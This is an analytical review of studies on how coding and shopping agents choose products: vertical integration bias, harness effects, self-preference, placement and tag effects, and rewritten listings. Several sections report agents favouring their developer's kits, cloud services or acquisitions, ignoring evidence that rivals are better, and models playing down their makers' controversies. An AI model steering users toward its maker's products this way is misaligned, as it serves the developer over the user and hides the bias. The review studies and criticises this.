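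In Armature's published sessions, the agents mentioned PayPal 139 times and never picked it. Pinggy lists several similar cases:

| Product | Mentions | Picks |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal (payments) | 139 | 0 |
| Adyen (payments) | 175 | 3 |
| LangChain (toolkit for AI applications) | 194 | 4 |
| Netlify (web hosting) | 152 | 6 |

Amplifying found the same gap in February. Claude Code mentioned Redux, a long-established library for managing the data a web page displays, 23 times and recommended it twice as an alternative, but never as the main choice. In Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026), which covers seven combinations of model and command-line agent, the package manager npm and the testing library Jest each appeared in all 42 answers in their categories but were never the first choice.

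Part of the gap arises because the agent usually picks one product per answer but can name several alternatives. When Stripe gets nine in ten payment picks, its rivals share the remaining tenth, however often the agent mentions them.

The rest of the gap is evidence against the simplest training-data explanation, that a model picks the name it has seen most often. npm comes with the standard software for running JavaScript outside a browser and appears in many tutorials. Yet the Claude models in the February study picked its newer rival pnpm 56% of the time and npm 23%. By contrast, the older models that Twist and colleagues tested mostly chose Flask over the newer FastAPI.

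Raw frequency in the training data explains these results poorly, but the data could still be the cause, because it contains opinions as well as names. A model trained on many posts about replacing Redux with something lighter would learn a lot about Redux and also learn to avoid it. A product can also appear often in comparisons but rarely in working code.

Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, is the most discussed case. It won 66% of the database picks in Armature's study, even though Supabase has three times as many mentions in training data, according to Enterprise DNA's *Coding agents disagree on vendors 58% of the time*. Outsiders can't count mentions in these models' training data, so the ratio is probably an estimate from other text. Even if the ratio is right, Neon may win because of what agents read during the session. In Armature's opening example, Claude Code preferred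 Neon partly because Supabase pauses rarely used applications. Comparing Neon's share in sessions with and without a web search would help separate the effect of training data from the effect of what agents read.

Neon's lead also depends on what counts as a database. In the Fable study, Neon appeared in 33% of database answers but was never the pick, because Amplifying counted it as a place to run PostgreSQL, which it recorded as the pick instead. When Ong and Vikati asked about managed databases in English for their comparison with Chinese models, Claude Sonnet 5 picked Neon in 45% of its answers.

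In the February study's Next.js project, Sonnet 4.5 used Prisma, a library that connects JavaScript programs to databases, in 79% of its picks for that job, while Opus 4.6 always used the newer Drizzle. Ong and Vikati attribute such shifts to more recent training data, and Lulla and colleagues also see this one as a sign that the mix of training data shapes preferences. But Amplifying's own July report gives the same training cutoff, August 2025, for both models. Both ran in the same version of Claude Code, so the difference must come from the models. It could be due to a different mix of text from the same period or to the later stages of training. Each model gave at most 15 answers on this point, but a drop from 79% to none is too large to be chance.

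### Whether the picks reach real software

An audit ends when the agent finishes its task, so it can't show whether a developer kept the tool. Public code offers a little evidence. Twist and Zhang examined agent-written pull requests and found only 345 that added a new dependency. Developers merged 198 of those, or 57%, compared with 73% of all the pull requests. They may have rejected the others for reasons unrelated to the dependency.

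Most of the additions were tools for testing and development, which are easier to replace than a database or a payment service. Only nine of the 345 pull requests were in JavaScript or TypeScript, the languages used in three of Amplifying's four projects. That is too few to check whether developers keep Drizzle or Stripe after an agent picks them.

The libraries that agents imported resemble the winners in the audits. Among the JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests, 483 imported the testing library Vitest and 97 imported Drizzle, while Jest and Prisma were not among the ten most common. However, Twist and Zhang used data from November 2025 on established projects with more than 100 stars, so the developers had probably chosen most of these libraries before the agents worked on them. Agents have more freedom to choose libraries in new projects, many of which are private.

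Suppliers can see some of this private activity. Armature quotes Vercel as saying in April 2026 that coding agents started more than 30% of its deployments, up 1,000% in six months. But a developer who has used Vercel for years may ask an agent to publish the latest version, so the figure doesn't show that agents brought in new customers. The Information's *Why Coding Agents Are Choosing Vercel as Often as Humans Do* reports that agents choose the company as often as people do. If so, agents may be following developers' web hosting habits more than changing them.

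Package downloads are even harder to interpret. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and Amplifying warns that its own download figures don't count unique users. A better test would be to find commits in which an agent first added a tool, then check months later whether the project still used it. Amplifying already tracks commits that agents have signed, but its index measures how active the agents are, not how long projects keep the tools they add.

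## Experiments on whether coding agents favour their developer's products

Claude Code named Anthropic every time Ong and Vikati asked it which AI model to build on. That may be favouritism, but Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has no tie to Anthropic, also recommended Claude more often than any other model when they asked it in English. A test for favouritism therefore needs to compare an agent's answers with those of models that have no tie to its developer.

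### Subtracting the picks of unconnected models

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, published in May 2026 by researchers at the universities of Zurich and Mannheim, makes this comparison for cloud services. The researchers built a benchmark, VIBench, from 20 scenarios in which a Python program needs an outside service, such as translation, file storage or speech-to-text. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba offer a suitable service for all 20 scenarios, and IBM for 18.

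The researchers tested ten models from Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI, all companies with a stake in the outcome. They treated OpenAI's and Microsoft's services as one group because of the companies' partnership. They used three other models, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and xAI's Grok-4.1 Fast, as controls. They tested no Anthropic model, so the results don't cover Claude Code, the most widely used agent in JetBrains' survey.

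The quantity they measured is vertical integration bias, the excess rate at which a model picks its provider's services. For each scenario:

bias = (share of the model's programs that use its provider) − (share of the controls' programs that use that same provider)

A program that uses two providers counts as half a pick for each. The model's overall score is the average over the scenarios, weighted by the number of programs it wrote in each.

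One of the messaging tasks shows why the subtraction matters. The program has to send a batch of messages through a publish/subscribe service, which passes messages between parts of a system. Google's models and the controls all used Google's service, Cloud Pub/Sub, so that choice doesn't show favouritism. Every other model used it too, except Amazon's, which used Amazon's SQS. If every run went this way, Google's models would score 100% − 100% = 0, and Amazon's would score 100% − 0% = 100 points. The prompt also calls the task "Pub/Sub Messaging", which is nearly the name of Google's product, but the subtraction accounts for this because the controls get the same prompt.

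Across all scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of the programs it wrote in single replies. The three controls used them in 28.2% on average, so Gemini's bias is 18.8 percentage points.

### Single replies and whole projects

Each scenario contains four small tasks. In the direct test, the model wrote each program in one reply, with no harness. In the agentic test, it built a ten-file project in OpenCode, an open-source harness that accepts any company's models. Four of those files matched the four small tasks, so the researchers could compare the two settings. Five runs of everything produced 15,600 single replies and 2,000 projects.

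Both bias columns in the table are in percentage points. The last column covers only projects where the model used its provider in the first file, and gives that provider's share of later files with loosely related jobs. The agentic test did not include three of the models.

| Model (provider) | Bias in single replies | Bias in projects | Share of later files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 | +39.2 | 90.3% |
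| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | −4.5 | +16.3 | 51.2% |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 | 66.1% |
| Nova-2 Lite (Amazon) | −13.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI/Microsoft) | +7.9 | +18.2 | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI/Microsoft) | +0.5 | +6.9 | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash (Alibaba) | +3.1 | – | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.0 | +3.3 | 77.8% |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | +2.9 | +2.4 | 14.3% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny (IBM) | +2.6 | – | – |

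In single replies, six of the ten models favoured their provider by a statistically significant margin. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus showed essentially no bias, and two models leaned against their provider. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Google's services in 44.7% of its programs and Amazon's in 11.8%. In projects, all seven models tested favoured their provider.

The scores for IBM and Alibaba are small partly because other models almost never use either company's services. Granite 4.0 H Small used IBM's services in 3.2% of its single replies, compared with about 0.2% for the controls. The ratio is large, but a 3.2% rate would bring IBM few customers.

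The larger bias scores are more trustworthy than the smaller ones, because the baseline comes from only three control models. In single replies, Grok used Google's services in 18.9% of programs and Mistral's model used them in 33.7%, so two models with no tie to Google can differ by 15 points. The significance tests account for variation between prompts and runs, but not for the choice of controls. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 71.4% of its project files, far above the highest control at 41.8%. Nova Pro used Amazon's in 53.1%, compared with at most 28.4% for a control. But GPT-5.4 used Microsoft's and OpenAI's in 26.8%, barely more than DeepSeek's model at 25.2%, so its bias of 6.9 points might disappear with different controls.

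The controls may also favour their own developers. Some scenarios ask for code that calls a hosted AI model, and DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI all sell access to theirs. Such a bias would make the controls pick Google and OpenAI less often in these scenarios, which would inflate the bias scores of Google's and OpenAI's models.

The increase in bias from single replies to whole projects depends heavily on how the researchers asked. With plain requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias rose from 30.9 to 39.3 points. When the prompt also listed the available services, the bias rose from −3.5 to +39.1, which accounts for much of the doubling in the table. Nova Pro showed the opposite pattern, with its bias rising from 4.9 to 51.0 points with plain requests and falling from 16.8 to 10.6 with a list. An agent building a whole project may choose one provider and use it in every file, which could magnify a slight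 initial preference, but the researchers did not test this.

### Listing the alternatives

Showing a model a list of its options doesn't reliably reduce this bias. In projects, the list reduced Nova Pro's bias by 40 points and GPT-5.4 Mini's by 9, but increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6 points. Qwen 3.6 Plus showed no bias with plain requests but 6.5 points of bias with a list. Perhaps the list led the model to consider Alibaba services it would otherwise have overlooked.

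For four of the models, the researchers varied the position of the provider's own service in the list, which normally had a random order. In projects, the models picked their provider's service 67.3% of the time when it came first and 30.2% when it came last. When the researchers left it out, the rate fell to 0.7%, even though the prompt allowed unlisted services.

In single replies, position had no significant effect overall because the models differed. GPT-5.4 Mini picked its provider more often when that provider came last, while Granite 4.0 H Small picked its own more often when it came first.

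So a short list can outweigh a model's tie to its developer. A company probably faces little risk from vertical integration bias if it writes its coding agent's list of approved services itself. If the harness supplies the list, the harness's developer can steer the agent's choices instead.

### How an early choice carries into later files

The researchers also checked whether an agent that started with its own provider kept using that provider. Four of the ten files in each project did jobs largely unrelated to the main task. In the messaging project, these files summarised results, checked messages for unsafe content, translated them and stored records. Any provider could do these jobs, whichever one carried the messages.

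Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file in 149 of the 197 projects where the researchers could identify a provider. In those 149 projects, Google's share of the later files was 90.3%. Alibaba's share was also high, at 77.8%, in projects where Qwen 3.6 Plus began with Alibaba, but there were only nine of these, so the figure is very uncertain.

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* treats this as a possible path to lock-in, where a developer becomes dependent on one company's services. But the researchers did not subtract a baseline from the 90.3%, so it does not measure bias. Many of the later files might have used Google anyway, since many involve translation, a task for which Zhang and colleagues found that models of all kinds mostly use Google. A better test would compare these projects with ones where the same model started with another provider.

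Staying with one provider can also be good engineering, since the developer needs only one account, one bill and one set of passwords. But a developer who wants a project to stay independent of any one provider should probably say so before the agent writes the first file.

### The same model inside and outside its harness

VIBench repeated the agentic test in a second harness, OpenAI's Agents SDK, and found broadly the same pattern. This harness did not make OpenAI's models significantly more biased. But Nova Pro's bias with plain requests fell from 51.0 to 26.2 points, so even a harness from an unrelated company can change how much a model favours its provider.

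Most developers use neither harness. They usually get the model inside a product such as Claude Code or Codex, where the same company wrote the system prompt and the skills. *The Quiet Bundling*, a 2026 article in the newsletter *Free Systems*, compares one model inside and outside such a product. The project began in a class on AI. The teacher had used Claude Code to build a "council" in which five models discuss a question and a chairman then writes the final answer, and Claude Code kept making Claude the chairman.

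The researchers tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3. In one experiment, they gave each agent 25 Python programs, each missing a function that needed an AI model. The programs contained neither an AI library nor a password for an AI service, so the agent had to choose a software kit, the library through which a program calls a company's models. When free to choose, Claude Code used Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time, and Codex used OpenAI's essentially every time.

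The researchers then told each agent that its rival's kit was faster and better documented, and cited invented benchmark figures. Codex mostly switched to Anthropic's kit, but Claude Code still used Anthropic's in 88% of runs. When the researchers gave Opus 4.6 the same tasks through Anthropic's API, without Claude Code, it used Anthropic's kit in only 16% of runs.

Another experiment asked the agents to design systems for high-stakes decisions, such as certifying an election or assessing a clinical trial, and to appoint an AI model as judge. With no suggestions in the prompt, both agents nearly always appointed their own developer's model. When the prompt included a recommendation for a competitor's model, Codex generally followed it, but Claude Code still appointed Claude 92% of the time, compared with 7% for Opus 4.6 through the plain interface.

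These gaps are so large that most of Claude Code's bias in these tasks must come from the harness. Claude Code ignored the benchmark figures, which the article describes as stubborn, but Opus 4.6 doesn't seem to have given them much weight outside the harness either. Its use of Anthropic's kit there fell from 22% to 16% when it was told that OpenAI's was better. The harness mainly changed the model's starting preference. The figures were also made up, so Claude Code was right not to rely on them.

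It is less clear which part of the harness is responsible. Claude Code includes a skill called claude-api, which gives instructions for using Anthropic's kit. In one record of its reasoning, the model wrote that the benchmarks seemed designed to push it towards OpenAI, then cited the skill's description as a reason to use Anthropic. The description only sets out when the skill applies and does not tell the model to prefer Anthropic. The article treats the skill as the mechanism, but its evidence is the model's own account, and the researchers have no similar record for the choice of judge. Running Claude Code with only that skill removed would test this directly.

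The model may also be responding to being told who it is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match the names of AI systems with good and bad words. On the ChatGPT website, answers from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, favoured GPT over Google's Gemini 98% of the time. Through the API, the figure was 53%, close to chance. Adding one line there telling the model it was ChatGPT raised the figure to 94%, while telling the model it was Gemini lowered the figure to less than 1%.

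Lehr and colleagues show that a harness can create a preference without mentioning any product, just by giving the model a name. Their task was matching words, which is very different from writing software. But if the same thing happens in Claude Code, removing the claude-api skill would not reduce the preference much.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nova Pro favoured their providers in VIBench's single replies, where there was no harness, so vertical integration bias can come from a model's training as well as from the software around it. A company can change a harness in an afternoon, and a user can sometimes edit it, but changing what a model learned takes more training.

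### Favouring a product without favouring everything from its maker

*The Quiet Bundling* also reports a null result. The researchers had both agents grade 25 pieces of Python code of varying quality, which they randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human or no one. Neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code with its own company's label. Both gave slightly higher grades to code labelled as human-written.

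The labels were random, so differences in quality can't explain this result. Earlier studies that found models favouring their own work often lacked such a control. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) cites research in which about half of the previously reported self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for each model's skill as a judge. The grading experiment tested only the label, though, so an agent might still prefer code written in its own style.

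Tests of how models talk about their makers give a different ranking from the tests of code. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI played down their own makers' controversies compared with other companies'. The study found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

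Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest bias in VIBench, and xAI and DeepSeek supplied two of its neutral controls. The two studies used different versions of the models, but a company's good result in conversation doesn't prove that its agent chooses software fairly.

*Value Leakage* (2026) found similarly mixed results when models estimated the chance that language models would lead to human-level general AI by 2035. The prompts included a social media post, which the researchers tagged with different companies' names. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the tag was Anthropic. A Google tag lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate by about 3.9%, and an OpenAI tag made no difference to GPT-5.5's.

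### Tools that OpenAI and Anthropic have bought

Both companies also own products that ordinary software projects use. Anthropic bought Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a browser and competes with the standard Node.js. OpenAI bought Statsig, which sells feature flags. Ong (2026) deliberately included both product categories in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, his March comparison of the two agents. He put 60 questions to Codex with GPT-5.3 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 across five sample projects, and collected 735 answers from each.

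The table shows how often each agent made a product its main pick in the relevant category.

| Product | Owner | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Anthropic | 13% | 63% |
| Statsig | OpenAI | 27% | 0% |
| Twilio (text messages) | Independent | 25% | 59% |
| Cloudflare Workers (hosting) | Independent | 49% | 9% |
| PostgreSQL's built-in search | Open source | 28% | 37% |

Each agent picked its own company's acquisition much more often than its rival did. Lack of awareness doesn't explain the gap, because both agents mentioned the other company's product without picking it. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 21 of 75 answers about feature flags but never picked it, and Codex mentioned Bun in 22 of 30 answers but picked it in only four.

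The samples are small. The 30 answers about running JavaScript come from five phrasings tried on two projects, with three runs each, so they cover only ten distinct combinations. One phrasing asked whether there was "something faster than what we have", and speed is Bun's main selling point. The Statsig result comes from 25 combinations. Both agents most often wrote their own code for feature flags, so Statsig was not Codex's usual answer.

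A bigger problem is that the comparison has no neutral agent. If Codex picks Bun less than Claude Code does, either of them could be the unusual one. The table also contains a gap of 34 points for Twilio, a company that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owns, so two agents can easily disagree that much for other reasons. (The gap for Cloudflare is less useful as a comparison, because OpenAI uses Cloudflare for its own hosting service.)

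Some of the difference may come from what the agents read. In the example Ong prints, Codex cited Statsig's documentation and pricing page, and Armature found that Codex searches the web far more often than Claude Code does.

Adding several unconnected agents, as VIBench did with its controls, would show which agent's choices differ from the rest. Testing models released before the acquisitions would also help. If older Claude models chose Bun just as often, Anthropic's ownership could hardly be the cause. Ong says he can't infer the cause or anyone's motive from the figures.

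### Dots and its built-in hosting

OpenAI's Dots, a personal agent launched in September 2026, goes further than recommending a sister company's product, because it comes with a place to put what it builds. OpenAI says Dots can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Dots was at first available only to Pro subscribers. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December at no extra charge.

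A benchmark by Amplifying (2026) found that when Dots builds an application, it defaults to OpenAI's own Cloudflare-based platform, ChatGPT Sites, instead of separate services from other companies. OpenAI's *Building a shareable site* explains that ChatGPT handles the code and hosting, and that a site can have a database and store uploaded files. A developer using another agent might choose a different supplier for each of these. With Dots, one default can determine all of them, and someone who later wants to leave may have to replace several services at once.

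This is ordinary vertical integration, and it is evident without a statistical test. Users also see the platform's name, unlike the name of a library that an agent imports in one of a project's many files. But people who ask Dots for a website may not realise that they are choosing a hosting company, particularly if they have never chosen one before.

### Bias in effect and bias by design

A company can bias its agent on purpose or by accident. Finke and Casper consider a third possibility for their own results, that the preference emerged in the model without resulting from any particular decision. This possibility also applies to code.

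*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* warns that its results are not evidence of intent, since they measure only what the finished code contains. Some of the results fit poorly with a deliberate policy. Amazon's Nova Pro favoured Amazon by 12.2 points in single replies, while Nova-2 Lite used Amazon 13.8 points less than the controls did and favoured Google's cloud instead. Amazon would presumably have noticed this if it wanted its models to promote its own cloud. Google's two models also leaned in opposite directions.

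The claude-api skill is more clearly a deliberate choice, though perhaps not one meant to exclude rivals. Anthropic decided to ship instructions for its own tools with Claude Code, which is normal for a company. The experiments suggest that these instructions, or something else in the harness, also make the model choose Anthropic when the user expressed no preference. Anthropic may not have intended or expected this effect, but it can no longer call it unforeseeable now that these figures have been published.

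Both companies have published rules that seem to prohibit this kind of bias. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Finke and Casper quote, opposes letting Claude "privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users". OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering the user in pursuit of its own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts. An agent that picks its maker's kit in nearly every run seems to conflict with these rules, unless the kit is usually the best choice for the user, which none of the experiments measured.

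### When an agent's own tools are a reasonable default

There are good reasons to let an agent start with its developer's tools. Somebody who uses Claude Code to add an AI feature may well expect the feature to use Claude, and *The Quiet Bundling* accepts that such a preference is natural. The developer can test its agent with its own products, keep the instructions up to date and fix problems in either the agent or the products. The user may also already have an account with the developer.

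The comparison between Dots and another agent, Muse, gives this argument some support. Amplifying gave both agents the same request for an application. Dots published its version through ChatGPT Sites. Muse built servers, databases and sign-in pages with four different sets of tools, then tried to put them online through temporary connections but did not finish. For a user who can't set up hosting, a working site on OpenAI's platform is better than an unfinished one that favours no supplier.

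The usual reply is that this justifies a default only if users know about it and can change it. The Claude Code results are limited evidence that users can't change it, because the prompt said that OpenAI's kit was better but did not tell the agent to use it. An explicit instruction would probably work in most cases, as naming the service usually did for Zhang and colleagues. The concern in *The Quiet Bundling* is more about weaker forms of control. If evidence that a rival is better doesn't change the agent's pick, the user has to know in advance which product to use and insist on it.

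Disclosure is harder, because one session reveals little. An agent could add a line saying that it had used Anthropic's kit and that OpenAI's would also work. The user would then know about the pick, but not that the agent makes the same one in more than 80% of projects. Finke and Casper point out that the bias they found is invisible in normal use and shows up only in large statistical tests. Companies would therefore need to publish how often their agents pick the company's own products, next to the rates for agents with no stake in them. VIBench's researchers have released the materials needed to repeat their tests, so a company could adapt them to the harness it sells.

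## Randomised experiments on shopping agents

Researchers can control a listing in an online shop more easily than a database, because the listing consists mostly of a title, a picture, a price, a star rating and a position on the page. Two databases differ in so many ways that researchers can rarely change one feature and hold the rest fixed. With listings, they can vary the features at random, have a shopping agent choose thousands of times, and see which changes affect its choice. The agents' developers make few of the goods in these trials, so the trials mainly measure how much shops and sellers can influence an agent.

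### A mock shop with eight listings

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (August 2025, revised October 2025). Three of the researchers work at Columbia or Yale and two at the company MyCustomAI. The shop has eight real Amazon listings for each of eight kinds of product, from toilet paper to washing machines. The agent can't open product pages. It sees only a screenshot of the eight listings, arranged in two rows of four, and puts one in the basket.

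The agent receives a deliberately vague request, such as to help someone find a good stapler. It is told that the person has no particular requirements, so it should judge what would suit a typical person.

The researchers first ran this request 1,000 times for each kind of product, changing only the order of the listings. The models often disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Google owns Fitbit, but Gemini showed no sign of favouring its own company here. None of the models ever chose some products, including the staplers from Amazon Basics and Arrow. A thousand people would probably have bought a few of each because their tastes and budgets differ, but an agent given the same vague request a thousand times tends to apply the same criteria each time.

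### What a place on the page is worth

For the main experiment, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each kind of product. They shuffled the listings, slightly altered the prices, ratings and review counts, and gave some listings one of three tags: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the shop) or a warning that only a few were left. They assigned these changes at random, so differences in quality can't explain the effects.

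They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard economic model of how people choose among options. It gives each listing a score:

score = row + column + tags + a·ln(price) + b·rating + c·ln(reviews) + product

The last term is the product's general appeal to the model, which covers its brand, picture and description. The probability that the agent picks listing *j* depends on its score compared with the scores of all eight:

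P(j) = exp(scoreⱼ) / Σₖ exp(scoreₖ)

Because of the exponentials, adding a fixed amount to a listing's score multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, so a listing there has exp(1.224), or 3.4, times the odds of an identical listing directly below it. On a page of eight identical products, the top row therefore gets 3.4 picks for every one in the bottom row, or about 77% of the total (3.4 / 4.4).

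The same calculation works for the columns. The table shows the shares the published coefficients imply for eight identical products. An agent that ignored position would pick from the top row 50% of the time and from each column 25% of the time.

| Model | Top row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 15% | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 51% | 17% | 16% | 16% |
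| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 22% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

All three models favour the top row, but their column preferences differ. GPT-4.1 makes half its picks from the first column, which Claude Sonnet 4 picks from least. Claude picks a product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often when the product is moved to the middle of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner has only half that effect. A shop therefore can't sell a single position as the best for every agent.

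Telling the agent to ignore position did little to reduce these effects. Position also mattered when the researchers replaced the visual page with a plain text list of products with their prices, ratings and tags, much as a shop might send data directly to an agent, so the effects did not come from the way the models read images. With the text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

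These are 2025 models, and developers have released several generations since. A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, with the same title as the paper, includes Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It lists the same main findings, including that position effects differ between models.

### Tags and missed bargains

The shop's endorsement had the largest effect of any tag. The table shows how each tag, or a slightly better rating, changes how often the agent picks a product it would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

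| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating up by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The warning about low stock had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and put Gemini off slightly.

Advertisers can still gain from sponsorship, because the penalty applies only to the tag and sponsored listings usually get a better position. If a seller pays to move from the bottom row to the top and also gets the tag, the coefficients imply that its odds of being chosen still roughly triple with Claude Sonnet 4 and more than double with GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash they rise by only 8%, so the advertisement may not be worth buying.

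The results for endorsements matter more for gatekeeping because the shop decides which product gets the tag, and the agent treats the tag as evidence of quality. If a shop gave the tag to its own brand, it could more than quadruple that brand's sales to Gemini users, provided the product started with a 10% share. An agent that works for the buyer can therefore pass on the shop's bias.

Allouah and colleagues also express these effects as prices. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller that moves up a row could roughly double its price and still sell as much. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it could charge about 17% more. Another of their experiments suggests that the position effect is not very expensive for shoppers, despite these figures.

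In that experiment, all eight products were identical except that one was cheaper. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the cheaper one every time when the discount was 10%, while the logit model predicts it would do so only about 15% of the time. The model's coefficients come from pages of products that differ in many ways, and they clearly don't apply when one product is better in one respect and otherwise identical to the rest. So the agents probably wouldn't pay double for the same stapler just because it was in the top row. Position seems to matter most when the products are hard to compare.

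*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also measures a marketing cue by the price premium it can offset, but warns against ranking models this way. A model that reacts weakly to price will appear to place a high value on everything else. In ACES, the Overall Pick tag adds 79% more to a listing's score with Gemini 2.5 Flash than with Claude Sonnet 4. The price increase that the tag can offset differs less between the two models (138% for Gemini and 92% for Claude), because Gemini reacts more strongly to price.

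Agents sometimes missed small advantages even when nothing else differed. GPT-4.1 failed to pick a product discounted by 1% in 9.3% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4 almost always picked the discounted product, but in 28.7% of runs it failed to pick a product rated 0.1 stars higher than its otherwise identical rivals. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, failed the same ratings test only 6.7% of the time, so newer models aren't always better at this. Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed it. Missing a 1% discount costs the shopper little, but the seller may lose more because it can't rely on a small price cut to win the sale.

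### Rewritten descriptions and updated models

If agents respond predictably to listings, sellers can write listings for them. To test this, Allouah and colleagues randomly chose one product in each category from those with some sales. They asked a second model to rewrite the product's description, showing it the page and every product's market share and telling it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. They ran the shopping agents on the same 200 shuffled pages with the old description and the new one.

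On average, the product with the rewritten description gained 2.7 percentage points of market share with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Claude gain is only just statistically significant. In 18 of the 24 combinations of product and model, the new description made no statistically significant difference. In the other six, the gains ranged from 9 to 24 points, and the largest was for a phone case when Gemini was the shopper. Chance alone would probably have produced only one or two such results.

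Only one seller in each category rewrote its description to get the 24-point gain, which would be remarkable in ordinary marketing for a few changed words. Rivals could quickly do the same, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if every seller used a model to write its listings. It's also unclear whether shoppers would benefit, because market shares don't show whether a rewrite described a good product more clearly, which helps the agent choose well, or only suited the agent's tendencies.

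Sellers can also lose sales when an agent's model is updated, even if nothing about the shop or its products has changed. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. Market shares moved substantially between products, and the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. A seller that had paid for a particular place, or written its listing to suit the preview version, might suddenly have lost that advantage without knowing why.

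### Agents that can open product pages

ACES shows every product at once, but a real shopper first has to decide which listings to open. Wadi and Ma (2026) study both this decision and the final choice in *Does Rank Still Matter?*. They ran 7,000 sessions with five models, varied how much reasoning each model did before acting, and compared the results with field data on human shoppers.

The agents searched more widely than people did. Like people, they were less likely to open listings further down the ranking, but the effect was smaller. They opened listings in the middle of the ranking least often, a pattern that the human data didn't show. This fits a known tendency of language models to overlook material in the middle of a long text. The worst position for a listing in a shop used by agents may therefore be the middle of the results rather than the bottom.

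Position affected the agents' choice of product mainly at low levels of reasoning. In every model that penalised middle listings, more reasoning reduced the penalty. This probably explains part of the difference from ACES, which excluded reasoning models because they respond slowly and switched off reasoning in models where it was optional. The large position effects in ACES may therefore describe the fastest and cheapest agents better than those that reason most.

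Wadi and Ma conclude that what a listing displays may matter more than its position once agents do the searching. That seems right for an agent that reasons at length, but reasoning takes time and money, and its developer often decides how much the agent reasons by default. A developer that reduced reasoning to save money could unintentionally strengthen the position effect. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, published in October 2026, found a strong bias towards the first option, so the problem hasn't disappeared with newer models.

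### How often different agents pick the same product

If every agent had the same favourites, a seller outside that group would have no other agent to rely on. *Welcome to the B2A Economy* (Moore and Moore, 2026) tested this with four agents that people can use, Grok Bot, Muse, Instinct and Dots, instead of models in a mock shop. The study gave them 1,270 prompts covering both physical goods and software, and collected 11,307 completed runs. A product that one agent picked had a 73% chance of being picked by at least one of the others, and in nearly a quarter of cases all four chose the same top product.

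The study comes from organisations that benefit if sellers worry about agents. The authors' employer, Andreessen Horowitz, is a venture capital firm, and an earlier essay by Moore and Moore argues that companies will compete for agents' business. The firm's partner in the study, The Prompting Company, sells services that help get products mentioned by AI (TechCrunch, *The Prompting Company snags $6.5M to help products get mentioned in ChatGPT*), and its customers include Google, Cloudflare and Vercel. The article reporting the study is written as advice on how to get agents to choose a product.

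The 73% also overstates how much the agents agreed, because with four agents, each pick has three chances to match another. If each agent gave one pick per request, the two published figures imply that an average pair of agents agreed somewhere between 40% and 57% of the time. That is still a lot, given how many headphones or hairdryers an agent could choose from, but a seller that one agent ignores could still do well with another.

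This makes the result easier to reconcile with *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026), which put 215 commercial prompts to ChatGPT and Claude and found that they disagreed about which brands to recommend roughly two-thirds of the time. The studies measure agreement differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Latent Space's tracker also suggests that universal favourites are the exception, with one dominant first choice across all the models in 28 of its 161 categories.

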